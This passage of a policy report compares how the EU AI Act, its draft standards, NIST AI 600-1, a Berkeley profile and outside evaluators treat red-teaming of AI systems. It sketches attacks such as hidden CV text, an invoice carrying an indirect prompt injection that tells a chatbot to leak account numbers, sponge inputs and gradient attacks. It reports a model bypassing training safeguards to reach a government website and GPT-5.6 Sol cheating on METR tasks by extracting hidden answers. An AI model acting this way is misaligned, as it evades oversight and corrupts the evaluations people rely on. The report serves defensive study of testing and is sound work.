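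AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing assessment, which also covers the Act's requirements and often involves a notified body.

The provider has to repeat the assessment if it makes a substantial modification. Replacing the hiring tool's licensed model would probably count, since the old results on hidden text would be little evidence of how the new model handles it.

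### The standards that are supposed to fill in the detail

Article 15 doesn't specify which attacks to try, how hard to try them or how many may succeed. The EU leaves these details to harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow these standards. But if a company follows one whose reference is in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof, so an authority would have to show that the system doesn't meet those requirements.

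The standards are late. The European Commission first requested them in 2023, then replaced that request with its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) after CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The new request lists ten subjects, with robustness and cybersecurity as separate items, and calls for test methods and objectively verifiable criteria "where applicable". It set a deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the decision, which the two bodies missed.

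To save time, CEN and CENELEC then adopted an exceptional, temporary measure that lets a draft skip the final formal vote if the enquiry, a consultation of national members, goes well (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Comments from the enquiry are deferred to the standard's next version, so the first version companies use could still contain a weakness in a testing clause that someone pointed out during the enquiry.

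So far only the standard on quality management is complete. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that its reference has been in the Official Journal since October. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft that corresponds to Article 9, went to enquiry in May.

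| Subject | Document | Latest listed position |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Adopted 12 July 2026; Official Journal reference 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 | Project begun 4 August 2026; no draft listed |

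Standards work on robustness is the furthest behind. One page of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body, lists a draft on "Accuracy and robustness" for January 2027, but another DIN page lists a newer project on robustness alone. The committee seems to have split the subject, which probably means a longer wait for the robustness standard.

### Adversarial tests in the cybersecurity draft

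The cybersecurity draft is the only one of these documents known to name red-team testing. Its chapter on verification has separate clauses for poisoning resistance, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing, "composite and red-team testing" and acceptance criteria. The clause on adversarial testing covers how to identify relevant attacks, how to design and run the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. This assumption can greatly affect the result, because an attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which changes will fool it, while a job applicant can only submit a CV and wait for the decision.

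The whole chapter is about four pages long and the clause on red-team testing less than one, so the clause is unlikely to contain anything like the Code of Practice's detailed requirements for testers' skills, access and time. A composite test presumably combines several attacks. For instance, a tester might use a confidentiality attack to extract the tool's hidden instructions and then write a CV that exploits them.

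The draft also lets a provider use other measures if a technique is "not reasonably attainable", and justify them in its technical documentation. This is sensible for a small company that cannot afford to retrain a large model just to test for poisoning. But the provider decides what is reasonably attainable, and in most cases it also assesses its own conformity.

CEN-CENELEC still list the draft as not harmonised, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. Even if it is published in January, that will not change until the Commission adds its reference to the Official Journal. Until then, providers can look for test methods in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from ETSI, another European standards body, although the Commission addressed its request to CEN and CENELEC.

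### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards and other support, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, before the original deadline.

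| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The European Parliament confirms both new dates and says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards are in place. The second recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also mentions delays in setting up conformity assessment bodies. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 9 and 15.

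Fixed dates give companies more certainty than the Commission's proposal would have. But the duties will apply even if the robustness standard is unfinished. In that case, the hiring firm will have to decide what testing is adequate and defend its choice to a regulator.

### Could a provider comply without adversarial testing?

The argument that the hiring firm could not comply without attacking its own tool combines several articles. Article 9 requires testing to ensure that the system meets all the requirements in the same section of the Act, including Article 15's requirement that it resist attacks. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider has tested the system. It is hard to see how the firm could state this honestly without ever attacking its tool.

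Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues that the Act obliges providers to anticipate likely misuse and to keep their safeguards in line with current best methods. Synack's *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline* goes further, arguing that high-risk systems need adversarial testing because written policies don't show how a system performs against an active attacker. Synack sells security testing, so it has an interest in this reading, but its point about policies is sound.

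Lawmakers wrote "adversarial testing" into Article 55 but not Article 15, which supports the opposite reading, that they did not mean to require it for every high-risk system. Article 15 calls for "measures", which can be filters or access controls as well as tests. The law firm Lewis Silkin also emphasises that the duty is proportionate to the risks and circumstances, and that the listed attacks matter only "where appropriate".

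Outsiders have few ways to influence a credit-scoring model that uses 12 fields from a bank's own verified records, runs inside the bank's network and never retrains on new data. Its provider could explain in writing why most of the attacks do not apply. The provider could also rely on Recital 77, under which products that meet the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products can count as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirements. The general rules also involve security testing, but not specifically attacks on an AI model.

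Much of the disagreement depends on what "adversarial testing" means. If it includes running a prepared set of attacks and counting how many succeed, the hiring firm can hardly avoid it, because anyone can easily hide text in a CV and submit it. The credit-scoring provider might be able to justify skipping it. If the term means skilled people searching for failures that nobody has predicted, Chapter III does not require it of either company. The cybersecurity standard's red-team clause may make such a search normal practice, but providers will still be free to show compliance another way.

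## The red-teaming actions in NIST AI 600-1

NIST AI 600-1 is voluntary, but 13 of its 212 suggested actions name red teaming or adversarial testing. Some describe attacks in detail, such as getting a chatbot to repeat its training data, while others only suggest that managers decide where red teaming would be useful. By contrast, Chapter III of the EU AI Act, which binds providers of high-risk systems, does not mention red teaming.

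### Twelve risks and four functions

The profile follows the structure of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers working out what could go wrong in a particular setting, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers acting on the results. Each function has numbered subcategories, and the profile lists each suggested action under one of them. For example, MS-2.7-007 is the seventh action under Measure 2.7, which deals with security and resilience.

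NIST also tags each action with one or more of twelve risks. Six concern what a system might produce: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; confident falsehoods, or "confabulation"; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or abusive content; threats to information integrity, such as disinformation; and output that is biased or too uniform. The other six are data privacy, information security, intellectual property, environmental impacts, "human-AI configuration" (for example, people relying too much on a chatbot) and "value chain" problems, such as components from unvetted suppliers.

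NIST saw existing evidence for all of these risks in 2024, and it deliberately left out speculative risks of more advanced, future systems. The matching paragraph of the April 2024 draft has no such limit, and NIST also narrowed the text in other ways. In the draft, it counted mis-specified goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems as part of human-AI configuration, but the final definition omits both. The draft also described how red-teamers got GPT-4 to give general information about unconventional weapons, including potentially vulnerable targets. The final text drops this example, and the only finding it describes on this subject is that language models gave minimal help beyond a search engine.

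The limit keeps the profile usable, since it is hard to write a test for a harm that nobody can describe yet. But it is harder to justify now than it was in 2024. Loss of control over a model may have looked speculative then, but in June 2026 an OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training and got into an Australian government website. Loss of control is not one of NIST's twelve risks, though it is one of the four that signatories of the EU Code must always test for. NIST did leave room to add risks in future updates.

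### The 13 actions

NIST lists "AI actor tasks", such as development or deployment, for each subcategory, but does not assign actions to particular kinds of company. It warns that not every task fits every action. In the table, "testing" is short for test, evaluation, validation and verification.

| Action | What it covers | Risk tags | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV-3.2-002 | Adjusting roles over a large system's life, including for red-teaming | Human-AI configuration, information security, bias | Design |
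| GV-4.1-002 | Policies for measuring risk in context, with exercises such as red-teaming | CBRN, value chain | Design, development, deployment, operation |
| MP-2.3-005 | Plans for regular adversarial testing | Information security | Development, domain experts, testing |
| MP-5.1-005 | Role-play, red-teaming or chaos testing to find unforeseen failures | Information security | Design, development, deployment, impact assessment, affected communities, end users, operation |
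| MS-1.1-006 | Feedback or red-teaming by affected communities on whether outputs are fair | Bias | Development, domain experts, testing |
| MS-1.1-008 | Deciding where red-teaming would help most | Bias, CBRN | Development, domain experts, testing |
| MS-1.3-002 | Red-teaming or similar exercises with people who know or represent the context of use | Human-AI configuration, bias, CBRN | Development, deployment, impact assessment, affected communities, domain experts, end users, operation, testing |
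| MS-2.7-007 | Red-teaming for security | Information security, bias, dangerous content | Deployment, impact assessment, domain experts, operation, testing |
| MS-2.8-002 | Recording the instructions given to red-teamers | Human-AI configuration | Deployment, impact assessment, domain experts, operation, testing |
| MS-2.10-001 | Red-teaming for privacy | Human-AI configuration, information integrity, intellectual property | Deployment, impact assessment, domain experts, end users, operation, testing |
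| MS-2.11-002 | Red-teaming for bias as part of a fairness assessment | Bias, dangerous content | Deployment, impact assessment, affected communities, domain experts, end users, operation, testing |
| MS-4.2-001 | Regular adversarial testing, including of watermarks and similar techniques | Information integrity, information security | Deployment, domain experts, end users, operation, testing |
| MG-1.3-002 | Monitoring whether safeguards work, for example by red-teaming | Human-AI configuration | Development, deployment, impact assessment, operation |

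Nine of the 13 rows list deployment and seven list development. A bank that buys a finished chatbot therefore has good reason to think NIST wants it to red-team the product, whereas Australia's 2025 guidance mentions red teaming only for developers.

The tags in the third column omit four of the profile's twelve risk categories: confabulation, data privacy, environmental impacts and obscene content. The security company Mindgard nevertheless describes the profile as strongly recommending red teaming across all twelve. The missing privacy tag is probably a mistake, since MS-2.10-001 is about privacy. The omission of confabulation is more surprising, because NIST's description of red teaming includes finding inaccurate outputs.

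CBRN appears three times in the red-teaming actions, but none of them specifically calls for a red team to try to get weapons information out of a model. Two actions that don't mention red teaming come closer. Under GV-1.3-003, a company plans periodic tests for dangerous CBRN and cyber capabilities before it develops a highly capable model. Under MS-2.6-007, it regularly evaluates how people might get around its safety measures, which would be hard to do without attacking its own product.

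### Security attacks under Measure 2.7

MS-2.7-007 lists more kinds of attack than any of the other 12 actions. It includes testing whether someone could use the product against other people. A tester might ask the bank's chatbot to write a program that records what customers type, or an email that imitates the bank's fraud department and persuades customers to enter their passwords.

The team also tries prompt injection, which means putting instructions into text that the system processes. The tester can type them into the chat (direct injection) or hide them in a document, like the white text in a CV (indirect injection). If the chatbot summarises documents for customers, the tester could add a line to an invoice telling the chatbot to send the customer's account number to an outside address. An attacker could do this without using the chatbot, because the customer uploads the invoice.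 NIST notes that researchers have used indirect injections to steal data and run malicious code remotely.

The remaining attacks target the machine learning itself. They include adversarial examples, data poisoning and membership inference, which Article 15 of the EU AI Act also covers for high-risk systems. NIST adds model extraction, in which an attacker sends a model many queries to copy it or learn about its parameters, and "sponge examples", inputs designed to use up computing power. If a normal question to the chatbot produces 300 tokens of output and a tester finds one that produces 30,000, a hundred people sending that question would generate as much text as 10,000 ordinary customers.

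The action specifies what to attack but not how many attempts to make or how many may succeed. Nearby actions only partly address this. Under MS-2.7-004, the company chooses metrics for its security measures, such as the number of successful bypasses. Under MS-2.7-006, it measures what share of the recommendations from security checks it has carried out. If a red team made 20 recommendations and the bank had acted on nine after three months, the rate would be 45%.

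*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red teaming is performative unless the organisation tracks the problems, ranks them by risk, fixes them and checks that the fixes have not caused new ones. The rate in MS-2.7-006 would show whether a bank acts on its red-team reports, but not whether its fixes are good. For example, a filter that blocks every message containing the word "invoice" would count as a recommendation carried out, even though it would also block legitimate messages.

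### Privacy attacks under Measure 2.10

For MS-2.10-001, the red team tries to make the system output pieces of its training data, reveal personal, confidential or copyrighted information, or disclose the locations of users or people in the training data. The team also assesses what an attacker could do next, such as membership inference or model extraction.

Suppose the bank fine-tunes its chatbot on 50,000 old customer conversations. Before training, the team could add 20 conversations with invented customers and account numbers. Afterwards, testers give the chatbot the start of a sentence from each invented conversation and see whether it completes the account number. If it completes three of the 20, it has memorised some of its training data, probably including real customers' details. This test is convenient because the testers know what to look for and don't have to handle real account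 numbers. NIST warns that memorisation can create privacy risks even for data that appears in only a few training samples.

A model can also infer private facts that were never in its training data. The chatbot might conclude from a list of card payments that a customer is ill and mention it in a chat that a relative can read. NIST treats this as a privacy risk even when the inference is wrong. MS-2.10-001 focuses mainly on information that a system reveals, so a team that followed its examples literally could miss such inferences.

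### Bias, watermarks and surprises

MS-2.11-002 includes tests for bias that don't require a hostile user. Testers write counterfactual prompts, which differ in one detail such as a customer's name, and compare the answers. They also use prompts with very little context, such as NIST's examples "leader" and "bad guys". A tester could ask an image generator for "a leader" 100 times and count how many pictures show women. NIST also lists field tests and statistical measures of fairness, so red teaming is only one part of the assessment.

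Under MS-4.2-001, a company runs adversarial tests "at a regular cadence", with no interval given. These include attempts to defeat provenance techniques, such as digital watermarks that identify an image as AI-generated. A tester could crop and compress a picture until the watermark disappears, or try to add one to a genuine photograph so that people dismiss the photograph as fake.

MP-5.1-005 is the most open-ended action, because its purpose is to find "anomalous or unforeseen failure modes". A company can use role-play, red teaming or chaos testing, which means deliberately breaking part of a running system to see how the rest responds. For example, the bank could cut the link to its account database in the middle of a conversation and check whether the chatbot says it can't see the balance or makes one up. Because the three methods are alternatives, a company could do only chaos testing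 and never have a person attack the system.

The action belongs to Map, where organisations list their risks. This is a sensible place for it, because a company that follows NIST's order of work would discover an unexpected fault while it is still deciding what to measure. Under Australia's guardrail 4, a fault that nobody expected has no acceptance criterion and so doesn't block deployment. In the April draft, NIST put the same exercise under Measure and tagged it "Unknowns" as well as information security, but the final text has no "Unknowns" tag.

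### What goes into the record

Under MS-2.8-002, the company documents the instructions it gives its red-teamers. This record is useful because instructions can strongly affect what a team finds. People told to look for security holes may not report that the chatbot is rude to customers who write poor English, even if they notice it. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the account of a workshop where NIST presented its plans, also mentions these framing and priming effects.

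Under other actions, the company shares the results with the people who approve the release (MS-2.3-003), documents how the results affected the decision to deploy (MS-4.2-005) and keeps a history of its tests (GV-1.5-003). An auditor could therefore trace a fault from the tester's instructions to the release meeting. NIST also suggests publishing reports on a system's performance and improvements, but doesn't specify that they should include red-team findings.

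At the workshop, Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University proposed a much fuller list. Before an exercise, the organisers should settle which version of the model or system they are testing, what kind of attacker they have in mind, which weakness they are looking for, how they will judge success and who is on the team. During the exercise, they should state how much time, computing power and access the testers have, and which methods and AI tools they can use. Afterwards, they should decide who can see and verify the findings, and who will propose fixes.

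NIST's actions cover the instructions, the make-up of the team and, more loosely, the measures of success. They don't specify the testers' time, computing power or access to the model. The EU Code is most specific on these items, giving 20 business days as an example of testing time and setting rules on access to versions with few safeguards. Under NIST's actions, a red team's record could be complete even if the team had spent only an afternoon testing the public version of a chatbot.

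### Weak tests and four kinds of red team

In an appendix on testing before deployment, NIST warns that existing methods may be inadequate, unsystematic or a poor match for the setting in which people will use the system. For example, a model that passes a licensing exam for lawyers is not necessarily reliable at legal work, because the exam is designed for humans. NIST also cautions that trying to jailbreak a model may not systematically show whether it is valid or reliable. The bank's chatbot could resist every jailbreak attempt and still quote customers the wrong interest rate.

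The appendix then describes four kinds of red team. A **general public** team consists of ordinary people who might use the system or deal with its output. They bring experiences that the developers lack, and NIST considers them more effective in large groups. A larger group is more likely to include someone who triggers a rare fault. If one person in 200 would phrase a question in a way that triggers a certain fault, five testers have about a 2.5% chance of finding it, while 500 have about a 92% chance. These figures assume that the testers are a fair sample of customers and don't copy each other.

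An **expert** team has specialists in a field such as medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity, who can recognise a dangerous answer that looks harmless to others. Recruiting more bank customers would not replace this expertise, because they might not know whether a flawed laboratory protocol could help a terrorist.

NIST suggests a **combination** of public and expert red-teamers when suitable specialists are hard to find. The public writes prompts, and experts check or improve them. For example, a customer with heavy debts could write a desperate message that a bank employee might not think of, and a debt adviser could then alter it to see whether the bank's chatbot recommends an expensive loan.

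In the **human and AI** arrangement, people and a generative model carry out attacks together. This can be cheaper than using people alone, and NIST expects the two to be good at finding different harms. For example, a model can produce 10,000 variations of the forged-payslip request overnight, but a person is more likely to notice the chatbot patronising elderly customers if nobody told the model to look for that.

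For every kind of red-teaming, NIST recommends a team from varied backgrounds and disciplines that knows the field and is aware of the social setting. It also recommends analysing the findings further before they influence decisions. Members of the public who take part should give informed consent and be compensated. Panellists at the Carnegie Mellon University workshop also worried about psychological distress among testers who see extreme content.

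### What changed after the April draft

The April 2024 draft had 466 actions, more than twice as many as the final text, and 18 of them named red teaming or adversarial testing. The share of actions that name either one rose from about 4% in the draft to about 6% in the final text, but the final text omits several of the draft's actions on how to run an exercise.

| Matter | Draft (April 2024) | Final text (July 2024) |
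|---|---|---|
| Planning | Define the steps of a red-team exercise and the records to keep (MS-1.3-002) | Record the instructions only (MS-2.8-002, also in the draft) |
| Finishing | Set criteria for when an exercise is complete (MS-1.3-008) | Nothing |
| Judging the exercise | Metrics for the results, and a later review of how effective the exercise was (MS-1.3-004, MS-1.3-006) | Metrics only (MS-1.1-004) |
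| Recruiting | Consider the language, dialect and social setting of expected users (MS-1.3-010) | Involve people who know or represent the context of use (MS-1.3-002) |
| Regular adversarial tests | Mostly about provenance (MG-4.1-002) | Risks in general, including provenance (MS-4.2-001) |
| Checking safeguards | Field tests and user feedback (MG-1.3-005) | The same, plus red teaming (MG-1.3-002) |
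| Minimum set | Subcategories marked "foundational" | Nothing |

The last row shows the largest change. In the draft, NIST marked some subcategories as the minimum for organisations, and these contained 14 of the 18 red-teaming actions. The minimum included the privacy tests but not the security tests in Measure 2.7. The final text doesn't indicate where a company should start, beyond the general advice to consider its own circumstances.

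NIST had good reason to shorten the list. Few companies would work through 466 actions, many of them about watermarks and the origins of data, and NIST had asked reviewers whether it could combine or condense some. The final text also adds the advance test plan for highly capable models and the regular checks on whether people can get around safety measures, improvements that bring it closer to the EU Code. But cutting the action on when an exercise is complete saved only one line, and without it a company can stop testing whenever the budget runs out or the results look good.

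### NIST's evaluation work since 2024

Besides the profile, NIST said it would develop guidelines for evaluation and red teaming and create environments for testing AI systems as part of its tasks under President Biden's executive order.

Some of NIST's later work supplies detail that the 13 actions lack. According to Mindgard, NIST issued a new edition of NIST AI 100-2, its classification of attacks on machine learning, in March 2025. The profile's references include the previous edition. A red team can use the classification to make sure that it and the developer mean the same thing by "model extraction".

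That November, NIST (2025) reported on ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation from its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme. The pilot used model testing, red teaming and field testing. It collected expert annotators' judgements and users' impressions of the systems, and combined them in "measurement trees", which summarise different kinds of data. For the bank's chatbot, such a tree might have one branch for wrong interest rates, another for successful attacks and a third for customers who misunderstood their loan after the chat.

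The pilot's field tests respond directly to the weakness described in the profile's appendix, because they show how people use a system outside the laboratory. The pilot also gives red teaming a smaller role, as one of three sources of evidence. But it demonstrates a method, so a company still won't learn from it how long its own red team should work.

Like NIST, the US cybersecurity agency CISA treats red teaming as part of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which software engineers have used for over 40 years. But its definition is narrower. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* calls red teaming the "third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems", whereas NIST's profile lets a company's own staff form the red team if they didn't help develop the model, so the two agencies disagree on whether an internal exercise counts.

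### Berkeley's version for developers of large models

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's framework mainly for developers of the largest and most advanced models. Version 1.1, from the University of California, Berkeley, adds actions from NIST AI 600-1. The profile is also voluntary, but it lists nine steps that anyone using it should treat as the minimum. NIST removed a similar list from its own draft.

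That minimum includes red teaming twice. Developers should use red teams and adversarial testing, as part of extensive interaction with a model, to find dangerous capabilities, vulnerabilities and other emergent properties (Measure 1.1). They should also use red teaming to reduce risk during the model's life, along with measures such as independent audits and staged release. Looking for capabilities is much closer to what the EU Code requires than to most of NIST's 13 actions, which concern attacks on a product or faults in its output.

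The Berkeley profile also covers risks that NIST left out as too speculative or mentioned only briefly. Barrett and colleagues include loss of understanding and control of an AI system among the factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic harm. They also expanded their guidance on sandbagging by models during testing and on backdoors that may be impossible to remove.

Two of the minimum steps link the tests to a decision. A developer sets risk-tolerance thresholds (Map 1.5), then checks all the high-priority steps whenever it decides whether to proceed with a major stage of development or deployment (Manage 1.1). NIST's generative AI profile has no actions under either subcategory, although its action GV-1.3-002 is similar. Barrett and colleagues also quote the parent framework, under which an organisation should safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents unacceptable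 risks until it can manage those risks.

Finally, they recommend that each organisation in the supply chain take on the tasks for which it has substantially better information or abilities than the others. By this rule, the developer would test whether the model can help with a biological weapon, and the bank would test its own filters and account links.

### Should NIST have set thresholds?

Under GV-1.3-002, each company sets its own minimum thresholds for performance and considers them when deciding whether to deploy. Suppose two banks test the same chatbot with the same 1,000 attacks, and 30 succeed at each bank. The first bank launches the chatbot because it tolerates a success rate of 5%, while the second doesn't because it tolerates only 1%. Both have followed the profile, so a customer who learns that a bank "follows NIST AI 600-1" knows almost nothing about how well its chatbot resists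 attack. The action also doesn't rule out changing the threshold after seeing the results.

The lack of a numerical limit can be defended on the grounds that no single number could suit every organisation that uses generative AI. A 1% error rate that is harmless in a chatbot giving a café's opening hours would be alarming in one telling nurses what dose to give. NIST also describes the science of measuring AI and its safety as generally immature. A fixed limit on successful attacks would be less precise than it looked, because companies could meet it by choosing easier attacks.

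This is convincing for most of the twelve risks, but less so for the worst ones, because the acceptable amount of help with a nerve agent does not depend on whether a model's owner is a start-up or a bank. NIST could have set a common rule for those risks without affecting the café, for example a ban on releasing any model that experts judge gives substantial help with such a weapon. Even the Berkeley document, which is written for far fewer companies, leaves developers to set their own thresholds.

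The defence also applies only to the thresholds. Before testing starts, a company of any size can write down what result would stop the launch, how long the testers will have and when they will consider the exercise finished. For the café, that might take half a page. The April draft contained part of this in the lines on records and completion that NIST cut.

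## Who does the testing

NIST AI 600-1 and Australia's guidance both let a company set its own thresholds and supply its own testers. Only the EU's Code of Practice normally requires outside testers, and it covers just the most capable models of companies that sign it.

### Colleagues, reviewers and outsiders

Under NIST's action MS-1.3-003, a company verifies that its red-teamers are not directly involved in developing the same model. The bank could ask its fraud department to attack the chatbot, but not the programmers who wrote the chatbot's instructions. Another action, GV-3.2-001, suggests policies for independent evaluations in proportion to the risks. Neither action requires evaluators from outside the company.

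A colleague from another department will notice things that the programmers have stopped seeing. But if the chief executive has promised a launch date, that colleague will also know about it and may feel the same pressure to meet it.

Australia's 2025 guidance allows internal or external reviewers to carry out the independent review, and doesn't require them to test the chatbot again. The Australian government plans to require an independent evaluation that would go further, but only for developers of the most advanced models.

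Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't require outsiders either.

### When the Code requires outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to have both its own staff and "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test its model for each systemic risk. The company may therefore need one team that understands viruses and another that understands hospital networks.

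The evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience in testing models. They must have proper information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to access. These requirements don't cover who pays the evaluators or who else they work for.

The company has to give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power, by the same standards that apply to its own testers. It can run background checks on evaluators who might get access to a model's unreleased parameters. It needs the evaluators' express permission to store or analyse their prompts and the model's answers. Without this rule, the company could train the model on the test questions, and the next score would improve even if the model were no safer.

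There are two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an older one, or if the company searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the hospital-hacking model, it might assume that its own testers underestimated the share of networks the model can break into.

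A company could abuse the failed-search exception because it writes the call for evaluators itself. If the company offers no pay and a harsh confidentiality agreement, good evaluators may not apply. The AI Office could ask to see the terms. Smaller companies can ask the Office for help finding or supporting evaluators.

Appendix 3.5 applies only to the full assessment, so the lighter tests during training don't have to involve outsiders.

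### What access changes in a test

Suppose outside evaluators ask the hospital-hacking model to attack 100 simulated networks. Through the public interface, it breaks into two. With the filters switched off, it breaks into 11, because it still refuses most requests. The helpful-only version, which has neither filters nor refusal training, breaks into 40. The first result is the best guide to what a criminal can do with the product today. The last indicates what could happen if someone found a reliable way around the safeguards, which an evaluator with only the public interface can't measure.

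Evaluators also learn more if they can read what the model did and how it reasoned. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. But the model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

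| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | About 11 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust, but someone who received only the raw scores might have believed the highest one.

Testers can mount stronger attacks if they have access to the model's weights and internal signals. The Code mentions gradients, which show how a small change would affect the model's output. Testers can use them to calculate, rather than guess, which odd string of characters will make the model comply. With the weights, they can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, as someone who stole the weights could. This access is also the riskiest to grant, and the Code tells companies to protect the evaluations accordingly.

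Training records matter because testing a finished model can't reveal everything that happened during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model in internal use. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but the timing of the incident supports its argument. In its June evaluation, METR likewise said that an ordinary pre-release test can't establish whether models are learning to evade the company's monitoring.

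### What developers reported in November 2025

The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' outside testing with the Code's requirements. Much of the information came from the developers' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Most access reported | Longest test before release | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Early versions | Not given | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
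| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named, including METR and two government institutes | Helpful-only or base model | Two to three weeks | Evaluators, but pre-release work needed approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Model without safety filters | Three to five weeks | Google staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | Helpful-only or base model | More than five weeks | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
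| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government academy | Helpful-only or base model | Not given | Evaluators, without approval after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned | – | – | – |

OpenAI's longest test lasted at most 15 business days, while the Code gives 20 as an appropriate period for most risks. OpenAI also finished its outside tests only after many of its own staff had begun using the model. Google capped the number of queries, which can hide a danger that appears only after many attempts.

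On paper, Z.ai's evaluators had the most freedom to publish. However, the academy that tested Z.ai's model reports to China's industry ministry, so it may still face pressure from the state even if it is independent of the company.

### Who pays, chooses and edits

Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators for their time, which is reasonable because few specialists can work for weeks without pay. But an evaluator with three large clients knows that a harsh report might cost it a third of its income. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer they assess or depend on it financially.

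Choosing the evaluator can distort the result even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each of four teams has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one team misses it is:

1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 76%

If a developer hired all four and published only the most favourable report, that report would usually identify no problems. The Code limits this selective reporting by requiring developers to include every relevant test result in the Model Report to the AI Office.

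AI companies can also control how testers' findings are reported. OpenAI made the final decision on which of its evaluators' findings went into the document it published with GPT-5. At Google DeepMind, internal experts rated the severity of the harms that outside testers found, so the company could record an answer as minor even if a tester had called it dangerous.

Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The more serious objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, which would still be true if METR moved to another building.

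Government institutes don't depend on the developer for payment. In 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They assessed its biological and cyber capabilities, its ability to develop software and AI, and how well its safeguards worked. Each institute ran its own tests, which gave some protection against one team's mistakes. But a government without a legal right of access still needs good enough relations with the company to receive its next model.

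### The evaluator agreements of 2026

From February to March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning for a pilot exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

The terms for METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol were less favourable. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

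After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders "employee-like" access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to a METR team. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

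OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These assessments include red teaming but go well beyond it. Apollo, for example, will examine whether strong red teaming can make models work against their developers, and whether training gave them a reason to. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in December, to check OpenAI's own alignment tests.

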